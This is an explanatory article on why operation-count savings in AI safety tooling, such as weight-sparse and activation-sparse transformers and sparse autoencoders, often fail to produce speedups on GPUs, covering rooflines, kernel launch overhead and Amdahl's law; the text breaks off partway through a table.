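# Why theoretical compute savings in AI safety tools often vanish on real hardware

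## How a GPU spends its time and what an operation count leaves out

AI safety researchers build software to inspect AI models, prove properties of them, monitor them while they run and measure what they can do. Much of this software has to run often. A monitor that checks every chatbot answer runs as many times as the chatbot does, and a method for studying a large model's internals may have to process billions of words of text. Whether anyone uses a tool therefore depends on how much compute it needs, and people who propose a new one usually argue that it needs little.

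Claims of compute savings mostly rest on counting operations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a FLOP count is the total arithmetic in a job. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) Some authors instead count calls to a model, or state how fast the amount of computation grows as the problem gets larger. None of these measures wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, which is what the user waits and pays for. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), where wall-clock time also depends on how much data the chip moves, how many separate programs it has to start and how many inputs it handles at once. A method can therefore halve the arithmetic and save no time, or even run slower than the method it replaced.

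### The path of one matrix multiplication

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies matrices of weights, the numbers set during training, by activations, the numbers the model computes for the current input. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a collection of compute cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to a fast main memory. Each core contains Tensor Cores, which multiply small dense blocks of numbers and provide most of the chip's arithmetic speed. Slower general-purpose units in the same core handle other operations, such as applying a simple function to every entry of a vector.

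The GPU stores the model's weights in its main memory. To multiply a weight matrix by activations, it copies a tile of each into a small memory on the chip, next to the arithmetic units. The Tensor Cores multiply the two tiles and add the result to a running total, which stays on the chip while the next tiles arrive. Once a tile of the output is complete, the GPU writes it to main memory for the next operation to use. The on-chip memory holds megabytes and a large model's weights take up gigabytes, so the GPU has to read the weights from main memory again every time it runs the model.

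A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit, such as this multiplication. The CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, normally issues kernels to the GPU one after another.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists arithmetic speed, bandwidth (how many bytes per second the machine can move) and memory size as the three limits on any such job. Memory size determines whether the job fits at all. Arithmetic speed and bandwidth set a lower bound on its running time, and their relative importance varies enormously from job to job.

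### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a job performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. According to the course slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing school run by Argonne National Laboratory, this byte count can differ a lot from the number of bytes the program requests, because on-chip caches serve some of the requests.

A GPU can compute and fetch data at the same time, so a job takes at least as long as the slower of the two activities. Dividing the job's FLOPs by that time gives the roofline model:

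attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, the bound rises in a straight line and then becomes flat. It flattens where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio engineers call the machine balance. A job is memory-bound below that intensity and compute-bound above it.

For example, NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a data-centre GPU, lists a main memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. It also lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second) for 16-bit numbers, the "half precision" in which most models run, but that figure assumes matrices with zeros in a particular pattern. The peak for ordinary dense matrices is half that, about 989 TFLOP/s. The machine balance is therefore 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 FLOPs per byte. Any job that does less arithmetic than that per byte leaves Tensor Cores idle.

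Multiplying an n × n weight matrix by B input vectors at once takes 2Bn² FLOPs, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per vector. At two bytes per number, the GPU moves 2n² bytes of weights and 4Bn bytes of inputs and outputs. The intensity is therefore B / (1 + 2B/n), which is close to B when B is much smaller than n. For n = 4,096, the H100's limits are as follows.

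| Input vectors (B) | FLOPs per byte | Attainable TFLOP/s | Share of peak | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 10.0 µs |
| 8 | 8.0 | 27 | 2.7% | 10.1 µs |
| 64 | 62 | 208 | 21% | 10.3 µs |
| 512 | 410 | 989 | 100% | 17.4 µs |

The first row corresponds to a chatbot serving one user. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token requires multiplying a single vector by all the weights. The arithmetic in that row would take 0.03 microseconds at peak speed, but fetching the weights takes 10. A method that halved the multiplications but still read every weight would save less than 0.02 microseconds out of 10.

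In the table, 64 vectors take hardly longer than one. This is why AI services use batching, which means processing many requests together so that each weight is read from memory once for all of them. It also means that the same reduction in FLOPs can be worthless at B = 1 and valuable at B = 512. Batching doesn't help a single user who has no other requests to batch with. And although all requests in a batch share the weights, each has its own key-value cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that the model uses to process every new one. Reading these caches takes as long per request in a large batch as in a small one.

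### Fusion and FlashAttention

Between matrix multiplications, a model performs many small operations, such as adding a vector, rescaling, or applying a function to every entry. For each entry, such an operation reads two bytes, does perhaps one FLOP and writes two bytes back, so its intensity is a quarter of a FLOP per byte. If three of these run as separate kernels, each number makes three round trips to main memory. Kernel fusion combines the three into one kernel, so the intermediate results stay on the chip and each number makes one round trip. The running time can drop to a third even though the FLOP count does not change. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* recommends fusion, more data reuse and less memory traffic for low-intensity work, and keeping the Tensor Cores busy for high-intensity work.

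The best-known case is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others. For a text of n tokens, the direct method computes an n-by-n matrix of scores, turns each row into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the tokens' vectors. If n is 8,192, the score matrix has 67 million entries and fills 134 megabytes for just one of the many attention "heads" in a layer. When each step runs as a separate kernel, the GPU writes this matrix to memory, reads it for the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back for the averaging. At the H100's bandwidth, those four passes take about 160 microseconds. With vectors of 128 numbers, the arithmetic for the two matrix multiplications takes about 35 microseconds at peak speed.

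FlashAttention never stores the score matrix in main memory. It loads a block of tokens onto the chip, computes their scores against another block, updates a running average with the result and discards the scores. A standard softmax needs a complete row of scores before it can scale any entry, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and corrects the earlier partial result whenever a new block changes them. These corrections add arithmetic, and in training the method also recomputes scores it could have kept, so it performs more FLOPs than the direct method but still finishes sooner.

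Fusion also determines whether moving fewer bytes saves time. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on an L4, a cheaper GPU with a bandwidth of only 300 gigabytes per second. Quantisation, here storing each weight in roughly 4 bits instead of 16, cuts the weight traffic about fourfold, and on a memory-bound chip the roofline predicts a speedup almost as large. One token took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights it took 59.4, 45.2 or 17.4 milliseconds, depending on which of three software packages ran the model. The slowest, bitsandbytes, expands the weights to 16 bits in separate kernels before multiplying, which brings back much of the traffic that the compact format avoids. The fastest uses kernels written for 4-bit weights on that generation of GPU, and it ran 3.6 times as fast as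 the 16-bit version.

### The delay of starting a kernel

The roofline model has no term for the CPU. Before a kernel can run, software on the CPU has to select it, prepare its arguments and launch it, which takes microseconds. When kernels are large, this adds no delay because the CPU prepares the next kernel while the GPU is still running the current one. If the kernels are so small that the GPU finishes each one before the next is ready, the GPU sits idle in between.

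*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this waiting can hide differences in arithmetic. It timed several models on seven NVIDIA GPUs of the generations then in use, running them in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write models, and in two systems that compile a model before running it. On an RTX 8000 in PyTorch, BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model from 2018, took 13.6 milliseconds to process one input of 128 tokens. Four such inputs took 13.4 milliseconds, as did one input of 512 tokens and a version of the model with layers twice as wide. Each of these variants required about four times as many FLOPs or more, but took no longer to run. At a batch size of one and in half precision, the two compilers gave average speedups of 34% and 71% over PyTorch, but above a batch size of 16 the frameworks hardly differed.

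Their most telling comparison is between BERT and Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text by averaging neighbouring tokens every four layers. Funnel Transformer matches BERT's accuracy with 42% fewer operations and trains 33% faster, but it was slower than BERT at inference. The averaging steps add kernels, and at small batch sizes the number of kernels determines the running time. Funnel Transformer was also slower at larger batch sizes. For single inputs, BERT itself ran slower on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

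Chen's measurements of May 2026 suggest that the effect has shrunk since BERT-Base but not disappeared. BERT-Base is tiny by present standards, and bigger models give each kernel more to do. Qwen-2.5-7B has 15.2 gigabytes of weights. To produce one token, an H100 needs at least 4.6 milliseconds to read the weights and the cache for a text of 2,048 tokens, while the arithmetic would take about 15 microseconds at peak speed. The measured time was 14.8 milliseconds, so the chip ran at roughly a thousandth of its peak arithmetic speed and 31% of its bandwidth. (Chen's headline figure is 27%, which appears to rest on a slower run of the same step.) The L4 reached about 80% of its bandwidth, so the H100 produced tokens only a little over four times as fast, despite having eleven times the bandwidth on paper.

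Chen used CUDA graphs to find out how much of the shortfall came from the CPU's side. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels, which the GPU then replays after a single call, so the same kernels run without the CPU having to issue each one. Chen decided in advance that a speedup below about 1.15 on the H100, or above it on the L4, would refute the idea that launch delay matters on fast chips and not on slow ones. Over ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average time per token fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.26. On the L4 it fell from 64.5 to 62.8 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.03, because that GPU spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

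The experiment supports the prediction, but it explains less than Chen claims. The measured H100 time exceeded the bandwidth limit by about 10 milliseconds, and the graphs removed only 3.05 of them. A diagram in the paper attributes about 11 milliseconds of the step to launches, which is inconsistent with the measured saving. Even that saving includes several kinds of CPU work besides launching, such as the framework's bookkeeping. The speedup also varied in trial runs. An early single session gave 1.72, and a set of three sessions gave 1.27, 2.27 and 1.34, because the version without graphs ran very slowly in some of them. A single timing on a rented GPU may therefore reflect the machine's condition that day rather than the tool's speed.

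Batching increased throughput more than graphs did. With graphs on in both cases, going from one request to four raised the time per step from 11.78 to 14.75 milliseconds, so the GPU produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second. The larger batch also reduced the benefit of graphs, whose speedup at four requests was 1.11 for short texts and 1.04 for texts of 16,384 tokens.

CUDA graphs are inflexible and slow to record. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a recording only works if the shapes of the data and the order of operations stay fixed, which is awkward for software that does different things for different inputs. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recording takes tens of seconds to minutes each time a model server starts, because the server has to run the model while it records and may keep hundreds of graphs for different batch sizes. The paper's system stores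 the recordings and reloads them, which cut the start-up of one 235-billion-parameter model from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds. Servers use CUDA graphs despite the slow recording because generating text involves a great many short kernels and is noticeably slower without graphs.

### Amdahl's law

A tool is seldom a single operation, and an improvement to one part helps only as far as that part matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. If a part takes a share p of the total time, and a change makes that part s times as fast, then

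overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new method does one step of an analysis ten times as fast, and the step used to take 30% of the running time. The whole analysis speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37. If the step took no time at all, the factor would be 1.43. Chen's result fits the same formula. Graphs removed overhead that took up 20.6% of the H100's step time, which gives a speedup of 1 / (1 − 0.206), or 1.26.

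The p in the formula is a share of time, but it is easy to use a share of FLOPs by mistake. A part that does 90% of a job's arithmetic may take only 30% of its time if it consists of large matrix multiplications and the rest of the job consists of small memory-bound kernels. Making that part ten times as fast would then speed up the whole job by a factor of 1.37, not the 5.3 calculated from FLOPs.

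### Growth rates and constant factors

Theoretical computer scientists compare methods by how the number of operations grows with the size n of the problem. They write O(n³) when, for large n, that number is at most a constant times n³, and the notation leaves out the constant. This is useful because the comparison doesn't depend on the machine, but it doesn't show how large n must be before the method with the better growth rate runs faster.

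Matrix multiplication is the standard example. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with about n³ multiplications. With each matrix cut into four blocks, it needs eight block multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum and found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method recursively to the blocks reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81. Each step requires 18 block additions, compared with four in the schoolbook method. In theory, "the additions sort of disappear," as the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine, because the number of multiplications alone determines the exponent.

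On a GPU, the extra additions in Strassen's method can take longer than the multiplication it saves. Adding two blocks means reading both and writing a third, which is one FLOP for every six bytes, so the additions are memory-bound. For n = 8,192 on an H100 at peak speed, applying the method once removes one block multiplication in eight and saves 0.14 of 1.11 milliseconds. Its 18 additions, run as separate kernels, take 0.54 milliseconds, so the method is slower overall. At these rates it breaks even only at an n of about 32,000, though fusing the additions into the multiplications would lower that threshold. The schoolbook method's four additions take no extra time because the Tensor Cores add up partial results on the chip. For comparison, the larger side of the biggest matrices inside a layer of Qwen-2.5-7B is 18,944.

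Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem puts the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4. Outside researchers have re-proved the half that matters here, that methods can get as close to 9/4 as one likes. The other half, that no method can go lower, rests on OpenAI's own proof, which the company says it has formalised in the proof checker Lean. For n = 4,096, n³ is 512 times n^(9/4), but Maier writes that the result would not change practical computing. OpenAI's first proof that 9/4 is attainable did not spell out an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed an explicit one that comes as close to the exponent as one likes, and calls it "galactic", the field's term for methods with hidden constants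 so large that no real problem is big enough to benefit. Pass gives no figure for the constant. If it were as low as a million, the method would begin to beat the schoolbook one at an n of 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20,000 terabytes.

Asymptotic claims for safety tools are rarely this extreme, and some hold at ordinary sizes. But nobody can tell whether a growth rate helps without also knowing the crossover point.

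### Rankings that depend on the measure

Two years before *The Framework Tax*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google Research examined how often the usual measures of efficiency agree. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared neural networks by number of parameters (trained weights), FLOPs and speed.

FLOPs tracked running time fairly well among closely related models. One comparison used versions of a single vision transformer, an image-recognition model, that differed only in the size of the patches into which they cut a picture. From the smallest patches to the largest, FLOPs per image fell 84-fold and time per image fell 65-fold, from 7.17 to 0.11 milliseconds. The number of parameters rose by a tenth, so using it to estimate compute or running time would have ranked the models in reverse order.

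Between different designs the agreement broke down. EfficientNet, a family of image models that its designers had optimised for low FLOPs, offered the best accuracy for a given number of FLOPs or parameters. By images per second on a V100 GPU, the best trade-off belonged to another family, Swin Transformer. Even one design could produce such a reversal when the authors stretched it in different directions. They built a vision transformer with 48 layers and a shallower one with wider layers, at about the same FLOPs and parameters. On those two measures the deep model was clearly the better buy. On speed the wide one was not necessarily worse, because a chip can work on all parts of a wide layer at once but has to take layers in sequence. (These runs used Google's own TPU chips, so the sizes of the differences need not carry over to GPUs.)

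Dehghani and colleagues also collected earlier results from replacing dense operations with ones that need fewer FLOPs. Models with many zero weights had cut FLOPs by up to several orders of magnitude without matching speedups. Splitting a large weight matrix into a product of smaller ones can remove 75% of a network's FLOPs, but it could make the network slower on GPUs because the standard software handled one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

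## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Apart from any gain in speed, safety researchers want zero weights because they can make a network easier to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. This is hard in an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, because each neuron (one entry in a layer's internal vector) is connected to every input of its layer and usually responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all of these connections have zero weight, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs.

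The models are small and trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they froze as much of the model as they could at its average values while the rest still performed the task to a fixed standard. The unfrozen parts are the circuit for that task. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models (those without forced zeros) that predict text about equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to read. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the type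 to the end of the string.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe the contexts in which individual weights matter, then checked each description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model. In a separate pair of models with the same architecture, they held up for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. An independent researcher who replicated the OpenAI work on simple stories also found smaller circuits in most comparisons. But the replication showed that the removal step can produce a small circuit even for a nonsense task, so a small circuit isn't necessarily the one the full model uses.

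According to Gao and colleagues, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A sparse model has to be much wider than a dense one of equal ability, so the comparison is with a far smaller network. Even at that width, the compute would be manageable if the GPU performed only the multiplications by nonzero weights, since a matrix with 999 zeros in every 1,000 entries needs a thousandth of the multiplications of a full matrix of the same shape. Gao and colleagues designed their method for interpretability and never claimed it would be fast, and they explain in an appendix why the hardware can't use the sparsity to run faster.

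### Why a GPU cannot skip scattered zeros

Engineers call zeros with no regular arrangement unstructured sparsity. A fast kernel for dense matrices copies contiguous blocks of the matrix and multiplies them whole. On an H100, these blocks can be as large as 128 by 256. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzeros lie at random, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Blocks are practically never empty, so the kernel can't skip any. With 16-by-16 blocks, about 23% would still contain at least one nonzero weight, so skipping the empty ones would reduce the work by a factor of about 4 rather than 1,000.

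The alternative is to store only the nonzero weights, each with its position. The kernel then has to fetch activations from scattered memory locations and add the products to scattered outputs, so it can't copy tiles in bulk. Each activation is also reused less. In a dense tile with 128 rows, each activation on the chip is multiplied by 128 weights. When only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, the average falls to 0.13, so the GPU fetches many numbers that it uses once or not at all. Tensor Cores accept only dense blocks or one fixed pattern of zeros, so the multiplications have to run on the GPU's slower general-purpose units, the CUDA cores.

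Gao and colleagues argue that a special chip would not solve the problem. A chip that moves weights in tiles wastes bandwidth on zeros, while one that moves them individually needs wiring from every memory location to every arithmetic unit. That wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic units. They conclude that sparse kernels can never match dense ones in efficiency.

That conclusion is about operations per second. A sparse kernel can still finish first if it has few enough operations to do, and the paper's figures for the H100 allow a rough estimate of how few. Against the Tensor Cores' 989 TFLOP/s, everything else on the chip reaches about 60. Suppose a dense multiplication takes F operations and a share d of the weights is nonzero. At peak speed, the dense version takes F/989 and the sparse version dF/60, in the same units of time. The two are equal when

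d = 60 / 989 ≈ 6%

When more than 6% of the weights are nonzero, multiplying by all the zeros is faster than skipping them, even with a perfect sparse kernel. When only 0.1% are nonzero, the sparse version could be about 61 times as fast as the dense one, although it does only a thousandth as many multiplications.

In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the CUDA cores were faster only at "sub-1% sparsity levels", meaning fewer than 1% nonzero weights. (Most authors use "sparsity" for the share of zeros.) A break-even point of 1% instead of 6% implies that their sparse kernels reached about a sixth of the dense kernels' efficiency, each relative to its own peak. If that ratio also held at 0.1% nonzero, a thousandfold saving in multiplications would make a single matrix multiplication perhaps 10 times faster.

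This estimate assumes that the hardware processes many input vectors at once, as in training. When a model generates text for one user, the speed depends on how quickly the hardware can read the weights from memory. A packed format that uses two bytes for each nonzero value and two for its position then moves less data than the dense format whenever fewer than half the weights are nonzero, so sparsity can save time with far fewer zeros than the estimate requires.

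### The parts of training that stay dense

OpenAI's training runs did not achieve even the factor of 10, because the team's training code could not use the sparse kernels. Using them would have required reorganising the code in ways that slowed down experiments, which the team wanted to run quickly. Several large sources of overhead would also have remained even with better kernels.

A training step performs three multiplications for each weight matrix. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight. Only the first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies activations by error signals, which Gao and colleagues treat as dense. All three take the same number of FLOPs when dense, so by Amdahl's law, even a kernel that reduced the time for the first two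 to zero would speed up these multiplications by at most a factor of 3. Nearly all of the computed gradient is for weights that stay zero, but the procedure needs it to decide which weights to keep, since a weight that is zero now may grow large enough to displace another. Gao and colleagues think that an approximation could solve this, or that the training code could update which weights to keep only once in many steps.

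The models also don't start out sparse. Training worked better when the number of nonzero weights fell gradually, a process called annealing. In most runs it fell in a straight line over the first half of training, and in the largest and sparsest models over the first 80%. A sparse kernel that pays off only below 1% would sit unused for almost all of that time. If the gradient multiplication then stays dense for the remaining half, the speedup of the whole run is at most

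1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5

and with the 80% schedule it is at most 1.15. These ceilings are not permanent, because the team also tried schedules that reach the final sparsity within the first few steps and got a similar loss.

Training also uses as much memory as it would for a dense model. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, Adam stores 2,000 averages for each nonzero weight. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, training went noticeably worse.

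Selecting the largest entries, called top-k, barely adds to the FLOP count because it requires comparisons rather than multiplications, but the team found that it took significant time. It runs on the weights after every training step and also inside the model, where a mild constraint keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at various points. PyTorch's standard version sorts the numbers, which is slow. The team wrote a faster one that estimates a threshold, counts how many entries exceed it, and adjusts the threshold until the count is right. This needs very few writes to memory. An approximate method was expected to be faster still, but it made training worse in early experiments. It divided each matrix into groups and selected within them, and the groups happened to coincide with rows, which imposed an unwanted structure.

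### Regular patterns of zeros

If scattered zeros are the problem, an obvious remedy is to arrange them. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores support one such arrangement, called 2:4 sparsity, in which every group of four consecutive weights contains at least two zeros. The hardware skips those two and can at most double its arithmetic speed. (This is the pattern behind the H100's advertised peak.)

Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and measured some improvement in throughput, mostly for models with between 1% and 50% nonzero weights, but generally less than the theoretical factor of 2. The kernel has to compress the matrix into the special format after every update, which adds memory traffic. It also has to do this in two layouts, because the backward pass uses the transpose of the matrix. In 2024, Hu et al. addressed the second problem in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-Training with 2:4 Sparsity* by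 computing patterns that satisfy the rule in both orientations, and they measured real acceleration on transformer blocks of several shapes. For OpenAI's sparsest models, though, even a full doubling would achieve little, because the GPU would still perform 500 multiplications for every useful one.

The limits of sparse weights were clear before OpenAI trained these models. In *The Sparsity Roofline*, Shinn, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) set the smallest weights in small image-recognition models to zero and retrained the models, which kept almost all their accuracy with nearly 90% zeros. With 87.5% zeros, a network needs one eighth of the original FLOPs. But Shinn and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, a speedup of only about 1.5x without losing accuracy, based on the roofline limits of an A100. Their calculation favors sparsity because it assumes sparse kernels are as well tuned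 as dense ones.

Another test timed two sparse versions of one layer. In the first, the nonzero weights formed blocks of 32 by 32, and the multiplication took 24.4 billion FLOPs and 0.61 milliseconds. In the second, the nonzero weights were scattered, and the multiplication took only 15.5 billion FLOPs but 3.53 milliseconds, almost six times as long.

However, blocks that large reduced the image models' accuracy too much. Blocks of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 preserved it, but they were too small to make full use of the Tensor Cores, and memory access limited the speed of the multiplication. Removing weights also doesn't reduce the activations that each layer reads and writes. In these models, activations made up half of all memory traffic for a single image and most of it for a batch of 32. Interpretability researchers have another reason to avoid blocks. OpenAI's method aims to leave each neuron with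 a handful of connections that a person can trace, but a 16-by-16 block keeps 256 connections together.

### How much of the cost is the hardware's

The factor of 100 to 1,000 arises partly because the GPU multiplies by zeros and partly because the training method gets less ability out of each nonzero weight than it might. Gao and colleagues mention many dead neurons, which never activate and so waste the weights attached to them, even though the method tries to prevent this by leaving each neuron at least four nonzero weights. They also suspect that the method explores too few of the possible arrangements of nonzero weights. Faster kernels would not help with either problem.

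The paper doesn't estimate how much of the factor comes from each cause, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a sparse model needs as many nonzero weights as an equally capable dense model has weights in total, and trains on the same amount of text. If the GPU treats the sparse model's matrices as dense, that model takes 1,000 times as much compute as the dense one when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and 100 times as much when 1 in 100 is. Multiplying by zeros could therefore account for the whole range, though the match may be a coincidence, since Gao and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at their figure. Even if multiplying by zeros does account for the whole range, dead neurons would still matter, because without them the model might need fewer nonzero weights.

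Under the same assumption, if perfect software ran every useful multiplication on an H100's CUDA cores at full speed and nothing else took time, the sparse model would still be 989/60, or about 16, times slower than the dense one. To run as fast, it would have to perform as well as the dense model with a sixteenth as many nonzero weights. No result so far suggests that it could, so for large models, Gao and colleagues seem justified in expecting that their method will never be able to explain a frontier model completely or train an interpretable one from scratch.

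Part of the gap comes from ordinary, untuned software. The independent replication mentioned above uses code similar to OpenAI's release, but its author measured training about three times as fast. That speedup is valuable for a small research group, but it closes little of a 100-fold gap. A year after the original paper, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists the compute needed for training as a drawback of the approach. It adds that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

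Gao and colleagues propose using compute more selectively. They suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception. Small layers would translate between the two models' activations. In early tests on 4-layer models, changing one readable activation in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction.

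### Zeros in the activations instead

In March 2026, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA reported in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that unstructured sparsity gave real speedups on H100s. They left the weights dense and made the activations sparse, so most neurons output zero for any given token. Different tokens activate different neurons, whereas a sparse weight matrix has the same zeros for every input.

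This difference makes the zeros much easier to skip. If a neuron outputs zero for a token, the GPU can skip all the weights that lead out of it. In Cetin and colleagues' models, these are 2,048 numbers stored next to each other in memory. The kernel skips whole rows instead of picking out single entries, as it would have to with scattered weights.

The models use a common type of feed-forward layer with three weight matrices. The first, called the gate, determines which neurons are active. The second computes a value for each neuron, and the third combines the values into the layer's output. A penalty added during training pushes the gate's outputs towards zero. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29, out of 5,632.

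The gate multiplication has to stay dense, because the GPU must compute every gate value to identify the active neurons. Older sparse formats then need a separate kernel to collect the nonzero results of each row, and the extra pass through memory cancels much of the gain. Cetin and colleagues collect the nonzeros within each tile while the tile is still on the chip, so the same kernel that multiplies also writes the compact result. A second kernel reads that result and performs the other two multiplications together, only for the active neurons, so the whole layer takes two kernel launches.

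The table gives the change in speed compared with dense models of the same size. Accuracy is an average over seven standard reasoning tests.

| Weights | Processing text | Training | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −1.5% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | +7.1% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | +11.6% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | +21.9% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

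These gains are more notable because the tests processed thousands of tokens at once, where dense kernels perform best. Most earlier work on sparse kernels dealt with one or a few tokens at a time, when memory limits speed. The largest training gain may come partly from batching, because the sparse 2-billion-parameter model trained with a larger batch than the dense one and used 22% more memory.

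The speedups are nevertheless much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic. More than 99% of the neurons are inactive, but the gate and the attention layers still run in full. Based on the published dimensions of the 2-billion-parameter model, skipping the inactive neurons removes about 40% of the FLOPs per token. If processing time fell in proportion to FLOPs, the model would process text about 65% faster, but the measured gain was 20.5%. Stronger penalties raised the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to as much as 30% (23% less time), but reduced accuracy somewhat. By then the two sparse multiplications took almost no time, so speeding them up further would have saved little.

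The speedup also depends on the chip. Training speedups were larger on an RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with slower Tensor Cores than the H100. Dense multiplications took about twice as long on it as on the H100, while sparse ones ran faster. The new kernels slowed processing on a model trained without the penalty, where about 16% of neurons were active.

That last measurement suggests that OpenAI's sparse models could not use these kernels as they are. The models keep a quarter of their activations, which is more than 16%, and Gao and colleagues found that making activations much sparser eventually worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. The speedups also don't refute their argument about hardware, which concerns scattered zeros in the weights. A training technique may carry over more easily. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, over 30% of neurons died under the recommended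 penalty. Nudging the weights of dead neurons back towards random values revived almost all of them and raised the speed gain from 17.9% to 19.1%. Gao and colleagues hope for a similar remedy.

Activation sparsity can also directly aid interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to predict where the neuron would activate. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons per feed-forward layer as the dense one. Enlarging part of a network eightfold adds far less compute than a hundredfold increase in the total, although nobody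 has compared the two approaches on the same data, and a model of children's stories is a very easy case. Skipping inactive neurons again saves only part of the computation, because the model has to compute all 8,192 to find the 8 strongest. Even with perfect kernels, its feed-forward layers would need about four times the FLOPs of the dense model's.

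## Sparse autoencoders with a cheap decoder and a costly encoder

A less compute-intensive approach to interpretability leaves the language model unchanged and trains a much smaller network to translate its activations. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on legal boilerplate and another on Python error messages. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind release of more than 400 SAEs, lists debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by AI agents among the hoped-for uses.

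In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for training very large SAEs. Their largest has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They also found a profanity feature in a smaller SAE for GPT-2, and forcing it to negative values made the model swear much less.

Let x be an activation of d numbers and n the number of features. The SAE computes

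p = W_enc (x − b)

z = TopK(p)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero, which produces the sparse vector z. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder sums the K active directions, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts both matrices and the bias b to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to the input x. With 65,536 features and K = 128, about 0.2% of the entries of z are nonzero.

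### The six products of a training step

A training step on B activations involves six matrix products, and each takes 2Bnd FLOPs if the GPU includes the zeros in the multiplication. The table shows how many FLOPs remain if it skips them.

| Product | What it computes | FLOPs without the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | A score for every feature | 2Bnd |
| Decoder forward | The reconstruction | 2BKd |
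| Decoder gradient | How to change W_dec | 2BKd |
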